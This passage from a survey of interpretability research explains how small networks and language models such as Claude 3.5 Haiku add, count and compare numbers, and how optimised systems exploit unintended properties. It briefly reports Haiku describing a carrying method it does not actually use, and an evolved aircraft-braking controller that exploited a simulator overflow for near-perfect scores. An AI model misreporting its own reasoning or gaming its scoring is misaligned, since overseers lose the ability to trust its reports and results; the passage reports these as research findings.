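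The directions of the units are spread fairly evenly round the circle. Adding up their contributions is therefore like adding up thin rectangles to estimate the area under a curve, and the exact area, over a full turn of φ, is

∫ ReLU(cos(t − φ)) × cos(wc − 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)).

The ReLU makes this possible by cutting off the lower half of a cosine wave, which adds a wave at twice the original frequency. The output weights pick out this double-frequency wave, and the other components cancel when the units' outputs are added together. If the midpoint is on the far side of the centre, t changes by half a turn and 2t by a whole turn, so the answer stays the same.

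In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the sum over units differed from the integral by 3% to 5%. They also used the explanation to prove limits on this error from the weights alone, but these were much looser, at 48% to 70%. In 100 of the 151 networks, each unit's main input and output frequencies matched, and 82% of the circles in those networks had measured errors that were all below 10%. The integral therefore seems to describe most of these networks well.

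*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves a related result for ReLU networks with separate weights for a and b. Each unit has independent random angles for a and b, and its output weights use the sum of those angles. The probability of a correct answer tends to 1 as the number of units grows. Averaging over the two angles also removes the dependence on a − b, so such a network can have the Clock's logits without using attention to multiply. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also analyses how units with a single frequency and matching angles combine in a two-layer network.

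Yip and colleagues also found that the Clock formula fitted their networks' complete logits better than the Pizza formula did, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86 (1 is a perfect fit). This was unexpected because the networks had constant attention and should have used the Pizza. The cause was a weaker second wave in most units, at twice the main frequency, which adds a term proportional to −cos(w(a − b)) × cos(w(a + b − c)). When a and b are nearly opposite, cos(w(a − b)) is close to −1, so the term raises the right answer's logit where the Pizza is weakest. In the example with 1 + 4, the factor of 0.22 on the first circle would gain up to 0.90 times some constant.

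Zhong and colleagues had seen the same correction as extra circles, on which formerly opposite numbers are close together. They called these circles "accompanying pizzas" and judged that they had little influence on the final answers. Yip and colleagues' fits suggest that the correction considerably affects the logits, even if the network would usually pick the right answer without it.

### Multiplication as addition

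Earlier studies of multiplication modulo p had found networks that seemed to need every frequency, which suggested a messier method. In *The Discrete-Log Clock* (June 2026), Nguyen argues that the researchers had put the numbers in the wrong order before taking the Fourier transform.

When p is prime, the powers of a suitable number modulo p take every value from 1 to p − 1. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. The exponent is called the discrete logarithm. The logarithms of 2 and 6 are 2 and 3, which add up to 5, and 3⁵ is 5. Multiplying directly gives the same result, since 2 × 6 is 12, which is 5 modulo 7. Multiplication modulo 7 is therefore addition modulo 6 with the numbers relabelled.

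Nguyen trained a transformer like the one used by Nanda and colleagues to multiply modulo 113, leaving out zero. With the numbers in their usual order, the embedding had no prominent frequencies, and none of the 512 MLP units had most of its activity at one frequency. When the numbers were reordered by discrete logarithm, four frequencies stood out, and 496 of the units each had more than 85% of their activity at a single frequency. The pattern appeared for ten primes and in about 80% of training runs modulo 113. Nguyen examined weights and activations but did not run ablations like those done for addition, so the evidence is less complete.

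Discrete logarithms are hard to compute for very large primes, but the network only has to store 112 of them in its embedding, which takes no more space than storing the numbers themselves. All the symbols are equally arbitrary before training, so multiplying nonzero numbers modulo 113 is the same learning problem as adding modulo 112 with the labels shuffled.

### Permutations and a disputed mechanism

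Relabelling cannot turn every operation into addition. The order of the inputs does not matter when adding two numbers, but it can matter when combining two permutations, which are ways of rearranging objects. For example, swapping the first two of three cards and then the last two gives a different result from making the swaps in the opposite order. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two members, in which every member has an inverse that undoes it. The 120 permutations of five objects form a group called S₅.

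Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed a way to generalise the Clock to any finite group. It uses representations, which assign a matrix to each member of the group so that multiplying two members' matrices gives the matrix of their combination. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations of a circle. The network looks up the matrices for a and b and multiplies them together, then by the inverse of the matrix for each candidate c. The logit for c is the sum of the diagonal entries of the product, which is largest for the correct c. For rotations, this sum is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), the Clock's formula.

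In a network trained on S₅, Chughtai and colleagues found that two representations explained 85% of the variance in the logits. Keeping only that part of the logits reduced the loss by 70%. Removing the products of the larger representation's matrices from the MLP's activations raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. In their account, the units detect simple properties, such as whether the combined permutation moves the object in place 5 to place 1. The permutations that do this form a coset, a shifted copy of a smaller group within S₅ that has the same size as that group.

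Suppose the first permutation moves the object in place 5 to place i, and the second moves the object in place j to place 1. Together they move the object from place 5 to place 1 exactly when i = j. In an example from Stander and colleagues, a unit receives 2i − 6 from the first permutation and 6 − 2j from the second. The total is 2(i − j), which is zero exactly when i = j. The ReLU also outputs zero when i is less than j, so the network needs a second unit with the signs reversed. When either unit is active, it lowers the scores of all the permutations that move the object from place 5 to place 1. Knowing whether a permutation moves an object from one given place to another, for all 25 pairs of places, is enough to identify any permutation of five objects.

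Stander and colleagues took 128 networks and removed the units that did not fit this description, and 126 of the networks lost no accuracy. They also replaced the ReLU with an absolute value, which does what both partners do together. The networks stayed perfectly accurate and the loss fell, which the coset account predicts and the matrix account doesn't. They found no sign of matrix multiplication except in the simplest case, where the matrices are just the numbers 1 and −1. They argued that the logits resemble the representation formula because the number of cosets two permutations share is correlated with the formula's value.

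Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both teams had described single units correctly but had not fully explained how the units work together. They found that the weights are built from a small set of vectors that the representation's matrices only swap among themselves. For the main representation of S₅, these are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. A unit's input weights have this structure exactly when they fit a single representation, which one team had found, and are constant on cosets, which the other had found.

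This also explained why networks learned one four-dimensional representation of S₅ much more often than another of the same dimension, a question that Chughtai and colleagues had left open. The smallest suitable set has five vectors for the common representation and ten for the rarer one. Each pair of vectors needs one unit, so the common representation needs 25 units and the rarer one needs 100.

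Wu and colleagues tested each explanation by turning it into a program that proves a minimum accuracy from the network's weights. The program based on their own explanation proved at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks and took about a third as long as trying every input. The program based on the coset explanation could not guarantee any accuracy for any network, perhaps partly because its assumptions were too pessimistic. They also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network that could not have been using the coset method. The effects were in the same direction as before, so the original results were weak evidence that networks use cosets. However, Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of their networks.

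### At what level are the methods the same?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that the Clock, the Pizza and the methods of plain MLPs are all versions of one algorithm based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. For example, if a sum modulo 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, because no other number below 91 leaves both remainders.

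The Chinese remainder theorem requires a modulus that splits into factors with no common divisor, but 113 is prime. McCracken and colleagues replace exact remainders with approximate cosets, which are groups of numbers that lie close together on the circle for a given frequency. Each frequency narrows the answer down to one such group, and the frequencies together single out one number. They prove that, for random frequencies with equal weights, the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 113, their formula implies that with six frequencies there is at least a 90% chance that the right answer outscores every other answer by at least 0.6, where the maximum score is 6.

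McCracken and colleagues tested this on MLPs and transformers with one to four layers. Nearly all first-layer units responded to simple waves, and the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. Networks trained modulo 66, which has several factors, also favoured frequencies that give exact cosets. MLPs with a single hidden layer and no trainable embedding instead learned all the possible frequencies, the number of which is about half the modulus. They could not explain this difference, though an argument about maximising the right answer's lead over the others explains part of it.

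*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) offers a similar hypothesis in geometric terms. A pair of positions on a circle is a point on a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, and modular addition maps each point on the torus to a point on a circle. Under this hypothesis, different architectures all approximate the same map but use different intermediate stages.

Whether the Clock and the Pizza count as the same method depends on what someone wants to predict. McCracken and colleagues compare them to programs that search a graph in the same order but store their data differently. The description that covers both methods rules out the two obvious solutions, the table and the subtraction of p. It also predicts roughly how many frequencies a network will need for an untested modulus, but not which sums a damaged network will get wrong. With a single circle, the Pizza fails on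 numbers that are nearly opposite each other and the Clock does not, so for predicting errors they are different mechanisms. Chughtai and colleagues made a similar distinction when they trained 50 networks on S₅. They thought the general method was the same each time, but the choice of representations varied with the random starting point.

How obvious the solution seems also depends on the level of description. Anyone who has read a clock would find it natural to use circles to add numbers that wrap round, and a mathematician who knew what such a network can compute might well have suggested waves. However, Chughtai and colleagues knew of no earlier description of their general algorithm, and Zhong and colleagues knew of none for the Pizza. It is hard to imagine an engineer predicting a network that averages two points, estimates an integral to double the resulting angle, and corrects its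 weak cases with a second wave at twice the frequency.

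## How do language models count and add?

Unlike a network trained only on modular addition, a language model is trained to predict the next token of ordinary text, and it learns to count or add only because these skills sometimes improve the prediction. Researchers have traced both skills inside language models and found circles and curves there too. They disagree about whether the parts they found amount to an algorithm.

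### Counting the characters in a line

Much of the text that language models train on, such as emails, source code and court rulings, has lines of limited width. Predicting a line break requires the number of characters already in the line, the number that fit, and the length of the next word. The model's input consists of tokens, not characters, so it contains none of these numbers. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, solves this problem.

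In an example from Gurnee and colleagues, each line holds up to 50 characters and the current line is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42. Adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits because it brings the line to only 46.

A programmer would keep a running total of characters, subtract it from the width, and compare the result with the length of the next word. The attribution graph for this prompt contains the same steps, so in outline Haiku uses the obvious method. But it represents and compares the numbers in an unfamiliar way.

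When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages lay on a twisted curve. The curve is one-dimensional, because the count alone determines a point's place on it, but it took six dimensions to capture 95% of the averages' variation. A linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, even though the model doesn't store counts in the simplest way, along a single direction with larger counts further out. Ten features from a sparse dictionary cover overlapping stretches of the curve. On the word "called", for example, one feature for counts of about 35 to 55 was active along with another for about 45 to 65.

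A curve folded into a few dimensions is a sensible compromise because it keeps neighbouring counts close together and most others apart. On a straight line, 150 distinguishable counts would need very large activations or very small gaps. A separate dimension for each count would take up space the model uses for other things. In a simulation, points that attracted their neighbours and repelled all others on a six-dimensional sphere settled into a similar rippled curve.

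Haiku builds its count of the characters in a line with several attention heads in its first two layers, where an engineer would simply add up the token lengths. A typical first-layer head attends only to the last line break for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. Its output is roughly the number of tokens since the break times an average length of about four characters, with a correction for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. Different heads cover different parts of the line. Five of them together predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads from both layers raise this to 0.97.

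### Comparing the count with the width

Haiku represents the line width on a similar curve, at the position of the previous line break. An attention head gives a position more weight when a vector computed from the current token points in the same direction as one computed from that position. Some heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, rotate the count curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width.

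A single circle can illustrate the idea. Suppose the count i sits at an angle of 2i degrees and the width k at 2k degrees, and the head turns the count's point by another 10 degrees. The match between the two is then cos(2k − 2i − 10), which is largest when five characters remain. With a width of 50, the match is 0.99 at a count of 42 and 0.34 at a count of 10. The same rotation works for every width because the match depends only on the difference between width and count. The Clock method in small networks also compares numbers by the angle between them. Haiku's extra dimensions allow a sharper peak than one circle can give.

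One of Haiku's boundary heads produces similar outputs when 5 characters are left and when 17 are left, so one head is not enough. The model uses about three such heads in a layer, each with a different offset, and the sum of their outputs differs between the two cases. After finding one boundary head, Gurnee and colleagues correctly predicted that there would be others.

Near the end of the network, Haiku represents its estimate of the characters remaining on the line and the length of the expected next word in almost perpendicular directions. On a graph with one quantity on each axis, all the cases where the word is too long fall on one side of a straight diagonal line, so a weighted sum and a cutoff are enough to decide whether to break the line. Gurnee and colleagues calculated such a boundary from average activations and tested it on real text, where it separated line breaks from other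 tokens with an AUC of 0.91 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The score is below 1 partly because Haiku does not always predict the next word correctly. The researchers expect the full mechanism to be more complicated for words that span several tokens.

### Interventions and "visual illusions"

Removing the count's directions from an early layer greatly affected the loss only where the next token was a line break. In a more precise test, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the count of 42 in the "aluminum" prompt with the average activation for other counts. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line. Changing the estimate of the characters remaining had the same effect.

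Gurnee and colleagues then tried to create the equivalent of an optical illusion for Haiku. In files that record changes to source code, the symbol "@@" can mark a place from which a line's length should be counted. Some of the counting heads, which normally attend to the previous line break, attended to "@@" in such files, so inserting the symbol into ordinary prose might disrupt the count. When they inserted it into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the length of the line, the heads attended partly to the symbol and Haiku no longer predicted the line break properly.

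To check that the symbol mattered, the researchers inserted 180 different pairs of characters at the same positions. Most pairs only moderately changed the probability of a line break, which had been 0.79. A few pairs, mostly code-related ones such as ">>" and "||", changed it much more, and these tended to be the pairs the heads attended to. A method that added up characters would treat all the pairs alike, so the result is good evidence for the account's claims about the attention heads. It is weaker evidence for the curve, because the prediction did not depend on the curve's shape.

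Gurnee and colleagues first tried to understand the behaviour with probes and patching alone, but made little progress because they were looking for quantities that Haiku does not represent separately. They learned what to look for from the sparse features. They still do not know how Haiku combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one estimate of the width.

### Do other models count this way?

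T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated part of the study on models with public weights, using web pages wrapped at 150 characters. The GPT-2 models predicted 12% to 20% of the line breaks correctly, while most of the newer models predicted 60% to 78%. T-Tech attributes the difference mostly to training data rather than size, because Pythia-410m reached 64% and the much larger GPT-2-XL reached 20%.

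The better models represented the position in a line on a smooth curve, with some differences from Haiku. The first three dimensions captured 94% to 98% of the variation in all the models except GPT-2, and the position was easiest to read in later layers than it was in Haiku. In the strongest models, the curve made about one full turn in 155 characters, which may reflect the test text, where every line had the same maximum width. The study reproduced the curve, but it could not show whether the models compare the count with the width as Haiku does, because it used only one width and did not intervene on any activations.

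Gurnee and colleagues also found similar curves in Haiku for the row and column numbers of tables. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, looked for such curves in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B for four ordered quantities: the nesting depth of brackets, the indentation of Python code, positions in tables, and the order of magnitude of numbers in text.

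The pattern held only in part. One dimension captured more than 90% of the variation between the averages for bracket depth and for table columns. Indentation needed two or three dimensions, and order of magnitude needed four or five. The averages for order of magnitude also did not lie in order along those dimensions. Bassi and Tomar suggest that the shape is simple when a model can get the quantity from the token itself, and more complicated when the model has to combine information from several positions or interpret the text.

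The result for brackets is less convincing than it looks, because a representation that only separates "no brackets" from "some brackets" would also vary mainly along one dimension. In a layer of Gemma-2-2B, the average activations for depths 2 to 10 pointed in nearly the same direction, and only depth 0 clearly differed. The probe for bracket depth was at least 99% accurate on its training examples but only 53% to 57% accurate on new ones.

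The rotation depended on the model. Bassi and Tomar scored how much each attention head rearranged the distances between values, with 0 meaning no change. For indentation, the highest score was 0.80 in Qwen3-4B, but 0.21 and 0.33 in the two Gemma models. Qwen's strongest heads kept the indentation levels in order, as Haiku's do with counts. Its heads also strongly rearranged orders of magnitude, but did not keep them in order. Patching the three main directions made it much harder for a probe to read each quantity, while patching random directions usually had almost no effect. Bassi and Tomar did not test whether the patches changed what the models wrote.

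### Adding 36 and 59

Anthropic's researchers also examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. The attribution graph for 36 + 59 contains two paths that run in parallel:

1. On the approximate path, features for numbers of about the right size activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60. This activates a feature for sums near 92.
2. On the exact path, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that pair of last digits. This works like an entry in an addition table and activates a feature for sums ending in 5.
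3. Features from both paths raise the logit for 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

At school, children add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5 and carry the 1. Haiku's method has no separate carrying step because the approximate path already reflects the full size of both numbers. Its estimate can be off by a few units and still lead to the right answer. An estimate of 92 leads to 95, but an estimate below 90 would be closer to 85.

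When the researchers asked Haiku how it had found the answer, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. But the graph for the question it had just answered showed the same two paths. Haiku probably learned to explain addition from written explanations, while training separately shaped how it adds. A model's description of its own method is therefore poor evidence of the mechanism it uses.

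The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in texts that contain no explicit sum, including a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, so Haiku uses the same table entry for explicit sums and for the year in a citation.

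### Numbers as helices

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B add. They found that these models represent a number n by its position on a straight line and on four circles, which complete a full turn each time n increases by 2, 5, 10 and 100 respectively. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, so they call the whole shape a generalised helix. It has nine coordinates, one for the line and a cosine and a sine for each circle.

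If a model adds by adding angles, 36 + 59 works as follows.

| Numbers per turn | Angle for 36, in turns | Angle for 59, in turns | Angle for the sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Odd |
| 5 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | Multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 6/10 | 9/10 | 1/2 | Ends in 5 |
| 100 | 36/100 | 59/100 | 95/100 | Last two digits are 95 |

The circle with a period of 100 would be too sensitive to noise on its own, like a Clock with only one circle, so the other circles determine the last digit. The line distinguishes 95 from 195. If the four circles had equal weight and scored answers as the Clock does, 95 would score 2.88 higher than 94 but only 0.19 higher than 85. Mistakes in the tens digit should then be more common than mistakes of one unit. Researchers studying Llama 3 8B's errors in adding several numbers found that its wrong answers were indeed close to the right ones in their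 digits but not in value.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a sum with the wrong first number and patched in a representation of the right one. The original activations raised the logit for the right answer by 8.3, and the nine-coordinate helix raised it by 7.2. Nine dimensions chosen to capture as much variation as possible raised it by 6.1, and a polynomial with as many terms by 3.1. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, which suggests that the helix's success did not come from the formula's flexibility.

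Kantamneni and Tegmark traced the sum through GPT-J in stages. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for a and b to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a + b, and later MLPs convert that helix into logits. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the method a form of the Clock. They have strong evidence for the helix representation, but their account of the algorithm is incomplete because they could not isolate the calculation that combines the two helices. The helix for a + b was also less important in Llama than in the other two models.

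### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues concluded in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) that language models use no single algorithm for arithmetic. They studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later MLP layers were enough to account for most of the model's performance on each operation.

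Many of these neurons follow a simple rule. One is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the logits for the numbers in that range. It therefore helps with 226 − 68 = 158 but cannot distinguish 158 from 159. Other neurons respond when a number is even, falls within a certain range or leaves a certain remainder. Each neuron raises the right answer's logit a little, and together they usually make it the highest. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such rule. They counted a match when the prompts that most activated a neuron overlapped sufficiently with those the rule predicted.

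Nikankin and colleagues tested the rules by removing neurons. When they removed all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on problems to which the rule applied fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. Accuracy on other problems fell by less. They also used the rules to predict which neurons the model would use for a particular problem. Removing those neurons lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons for other rules. They then followed Pythia-6.9B through training and found that the rules accumulated gradually, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier method.

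### Do the accounts conflict?

The two accounts partly describe the same thing. A wave that peaks at 5, 15, 25 and so on can also be described as a rule for sums ending in 5. Haiku's features for sums near 92 and for sums ending in 5 would both fit the rule types of Nikankin and colleagues, and these features also correspond to the slow and fast circles of the helix. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use waves, but think waves are only part of the mechanism.

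Nikankin and colleagues call the rules unrelated, whereas the helix account implies that a few shared variables determine what the neurons do. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons with values calculated from those variables, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence of shared structure. When asked which month comes six months after August, Llama-3.1-8B adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February. It represents the months on a circle, but it does not turn that circle by six steps, as one might guess. Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons in one layer that the model uses for all the tasks of this kind they tested. The neurons fall into separate groups, each of which calculates the sum for one period. These periods,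 such as 2, 5 and 10, suit decimal addition rather than the 12 months of the year.

"Unrelated" is therefore too strong a word for addition, at least in this model. Simple neurons can also perform a precise calculation together, as the angle-doubling units in small modular-addition networks do. Something similar might explain what the helix account leaves out, though nobody has shown this. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) also describes the addition mechanism as several interacting parts that a single label tends to hide.

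The evidence for separate rules is stronger for other operations. About 45% of the neurons important for each operation were unique to that operation. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that the helix did worse than a general nine-dimensional summary on multiplication and division, so those operations probably rely on more than the helix.

### Why models share the same periods

To find the origin of these periods, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, applied a Fourier transform to the embeddings of the numbers from 0 to 999. They found spikes at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, from GPT-2 to Llama-4 and DeepSeek-V3. The spikes also appeared in older word embeddings and in a simple count of how often each number occurs in text. People use round numbers more often, so the frequencies already follow a regular pattern in the text that models learn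 from.

A spike does not mean that a model can use the pattern. Suppose the embeddings of odd numbers lie, on average, one unit further in some direction than those of even numbers. This produces a spike at period 2. But if individual embeddings are scattered over hundreds of units in that direction, no cutoff can separate odd from even. Fu and colleagues prove that a spike is necessary but not sufficient for a linear probe to read off a remainder.

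Researchers trained models of about 300 million parameters on the same text and tested whether a probe could find each number's last digit. On a scale from 0 for chance to 100 for perfect, a transformer scored 85. An LSTM, an older kind of network, scored about 0 despite having a larger spike. When they replaced the numbers in each text with those from another text, the transformer's score fell to 29. When they drew every number at random according to its overall frequency, the score fell to chance, but the spikes remained. The score was 45 when each stretch of text contained only one number and 77 when it contained up to eight. Models therefore learn about last digits both from the words around a number and from other numbers nearby.

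Models can also learn periodic representations of numbers by training on addition. If a model splits long numbers into three-digit tokens, each token of the answer is a sum modulo 1,000, and the useful periods emerge reliably. When each number is a single token, the result depends on the training method and the random starting point. Fu and colleagues also trained models on numbers written in other bases. The models learned remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15 in base 15, but the probes did no better than chance in base 16.

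Different models arrive at similar representations because people write numbers in base ten and the models learn from similar text. Their agreement on periods of 2, 5 and 10 is therefore not evidence that these periods are natural for networks in general. Fu and colleagues warn against inferring a mechanism from Fourier spikes alone, a criticism they apply to Nanda and colleagues' work on modular addition. However, Nanda and colleagues also ablated individual frequencies, and Kantamneni and Tegmark patched the helix, so both groups' conclusions rest on more than spikes.

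### Carrying, and newer models

The most detailed accounts describe models released in 2024 or earlier. The evidence for the complete line-breaking mechanism, the "visual illusions" and the two-path attribution graph for addition comes only from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The work on helices and heuristics used GPT-J, Pythia and Llama 3 models. Tests on newer models, such as Qwen3 and Llama-4, mostly examine how they represent numbers or positions. None of these studies covers a leading model from 2026.

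Nearly all the work on addition also used numbers that fit into one token. Carrying becomes a problem in longer sums, because a model writes the first digit of the answer before the digits that determine the carry. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen3-4B adds three ten-digit numbers. They propose that the model estimates a continuous "carry potential" from all the columns to the right. In 123 + 392 + 136, for example, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11. The potential for the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and the carry is the whole-number part, 1. The hundreds digits add up to 5, and adding the carry gives 6 as the first digit of the answer.

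If the model's estimate of the potential is noisy, mistakes should be most common when the potential is close to a whole number. A true value of 0.98 might come out as 1.01 and make the digit one too large. Wen and colleagues found this pattern of errors, and also found that last-layer activations changed smoothly with the potential, even among cases with the same carry. The evidence comes mainly from reading activations, but the errors provide an independent check. The method resembles Haiku's approximate path more than the schoolbook rule, which works from right to left and carries only whole numbers.

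Networks can learn to represent the carry explicitly if the format helps them. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026), a small transformer learned to multiply four-digit numbers, writing a space before each digit of the answer. At each space, it represented the carry into the next digit as a position on a ring. The paper attributes the lack of a systematic carry in large language models to their training data, which never required them to learn one.

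## Do optimised systems use properties their designers did not intend?

The networks described so far calculate with the operations engineers gave them, such as weighted sums, ReLUs and attention. An automatic search can also use side effects, such as how one part of a chip disturbs its neighbour or how a computer rounds tiny numbers. The best-known example is an electronic circuit, which shows this more clearly than any neural network does.

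### A circuit evolved on a real chip

Adrian Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes an experiment from the mid-1990s with a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that users can rewire by loading a string of bits. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. It could use a 10 by 10 block of logic cells in one corner of the chip. Each design was a string of 1,800 bits that set what each cell computed and how it exchanged signals with its four neighbours.

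An engineer would normally time the input with a clock, but Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip. Each cell passes on a signal in a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the tones lasts 0.1 or 1 millisecond. Many people thought 100 cells this fast could not do the job alone.

The search began with 50 random designs. A computer loaded each one onto the chip, played it five half-second bursts of each tone, and scored it by the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones. The best design passed unchanged into the next generation, and the other 49 were recombined and mutated copies of good designs. An earlier scoring method had failed because it checked only whether the output counted as a logical 0 or 1, while the voltage score rewarded very small improvements.

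The best of the first 50 designs produced 5 volts regardless of the input. By generation 220 the best design mostly copied its input to its output, and by about generation 4,100 its behaviour looked perfect on an oscilloscope. Thompson stopped at generation 5,000, after two to three weeks and about 250,000 trials. Choosing the best of 250,000 random designs would apply about 18 bits of optimisation pressure. Thompson's process probably applied much more, since each generation built on the last.

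To find out which cells mattered, Thompson first set aside those with no path of wires to the output, which left about half. A program then fixed randomly chosen cells at a constant 0 or 1, and kept each change only if the circuit still worked as well as before. This form of ablation left 32 cells that mattered, and some of these had no path to the output. Fixing one of them severely damaged performance even though no other cell used its result. Thompson suggested that such cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling.

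### What the later analysis explained

Researchers later worked out much of how the circuit works. It measures how long the input stays high in each cycle, which is 0.5 milliseconds for the low tone and 0.05 for the high one. While the input is high, the circuit's feedback loops settle into a fixed state within about 20 nanoseconds. When the input drops, one part starts to oscillate, and the first 100 nanoseconds of the oscillation depend on how long the input was high. The other parts turn this difference into a steady output within 200 nanoseconds.

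The researchers reproduced that last stage in simulation. They also found that the unconnected cells lie on or beside the paths of signals whose timing is critical. Changing the time delays in the simulation had much the same effect as interfering with those cells on the chip, so the cells probably fine-tune the delays.

The researchers did not work out how the circuit remembers the length of a pulse while all its parts are inactive. They ruled out short pulses circulating unnoticed and heat from the circuit itself. Their best guess was a stray capacitance somewhere in the chip that slowly charges or discharges. Neither a full simulation nor a copy built from separate chips could tell the tones apart, so the memory seems to depend on a physical property of the FPGA that its logic diagram does not show.

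*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a 2020 collection of anecdotes by Lehman, Clune and colleagues, reports that the circuit worked only at the laboratory's temperature and used electromagnetic coupling. Both statements go further than the evidence. The circuit worked perfectly over the 10-degree range in which it had evolved, and at 43°C and 23.5°C its output for one of the tones was wrong a small fraction of the time. Electromagnetic coupling was one of the explanations Thompson suggested, and the later work established the role of the unconnected cells more firmly than the physical effect behind it.

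The circuit was also less dependent on one piece of silicon than it is reputed to be. When Thompson loaded the final population into a different corner of the same chip, the best design's score fell by about 7%. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reports that the same kind of search produced a tone discriminator on a current chip, so the basic result does not depend on 1990s hardware.

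### Side effects in software

Optimised systems can also use side effects of the software that runs them. Lehman and colleagues describe a system that evolved sets of rules for choosing which of several input signals to pass on. One solution seemed to have too few rules for the task, so the experimenters suspected a fault in the scoring. They tested every possible case, and the solution was right each time. It relied on the order in which the program checked the rules. For example, if a rule runs only when the one before it has failed, it does not need to state that condition.

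In another case, a search for a controller to brake aircraft landing on a carrier quickly found some with almost perfect scores in simulation. These controllers applied forces so large that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded a force of zero. This was a reward exploit, since the forces would have destroyed a real aircraft. The compact rule set, by contrast, did solve its problem, although it would fail on a program that checked the rules in another order.

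The collection contains 32 such anecdotes, selected from 90 submissions because they were surprising. It shows that these solutions occur in many kinds of search, but it can't show how common they are.

### Computing with rounding errors

Computers store numbers with limited precision. In the common float32 format, the smallest ordinary positive number is 2⁻¹²⁶, or about 10⁻³⁸. With some settings, computers round any smaller positive result to zero. OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017) describes neural networks that used this rounding to compute.

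These "linear" networks had no ReLU or similar function, but rounding to zero can take its place. Let m be the smallest positive number that the computer does not round to zero, and suppose each of two inputs contributes 0.6m to a unit. The computer rounds 0.6m to zero but keeps 1.2m, so the unit is active only when both inputs are present. A truly linear unit that gave zero for each input alone would also give zero for both together.

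Ordinary training can't easily discover this because backpropagation, the usual way to calculate the slope of the loss, uses the network's equations, which do not include the rounding. OpenAI therefore used evolution strategies, which make many small random changes to the parameters and estimate the slope from the resulting scores. The researchers also deliberately scaled the activations down to around 10⁻³⁸.

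On the standard task of recognising handwritten digits, a linear network trained by backpropagation got 94% of its training examples and 92% of its test examples right. The same network trained with evolution strategies at the tiny scale got more than 99% of its training examples and 96.7% of its test examples right. Both the training method and the scale differed, but a different training method alone is unlikely to improve a truly linear network's accuracy that much. The experiment shows that a search can find a network that computes with rounding when researchers set it up to do so, but it gives no evidence that networks do this unprompted.

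Engineers can easily remove the effect by keeping activations at an ordinary scale. They can also enable "denormal" numbers, which fill the gap around zero. Theorists have since treated rounding as part of the network. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025), for example, defines networks by their rounded operations, in formats from bfloat16 to float64.

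### Hiding a photograph in a map

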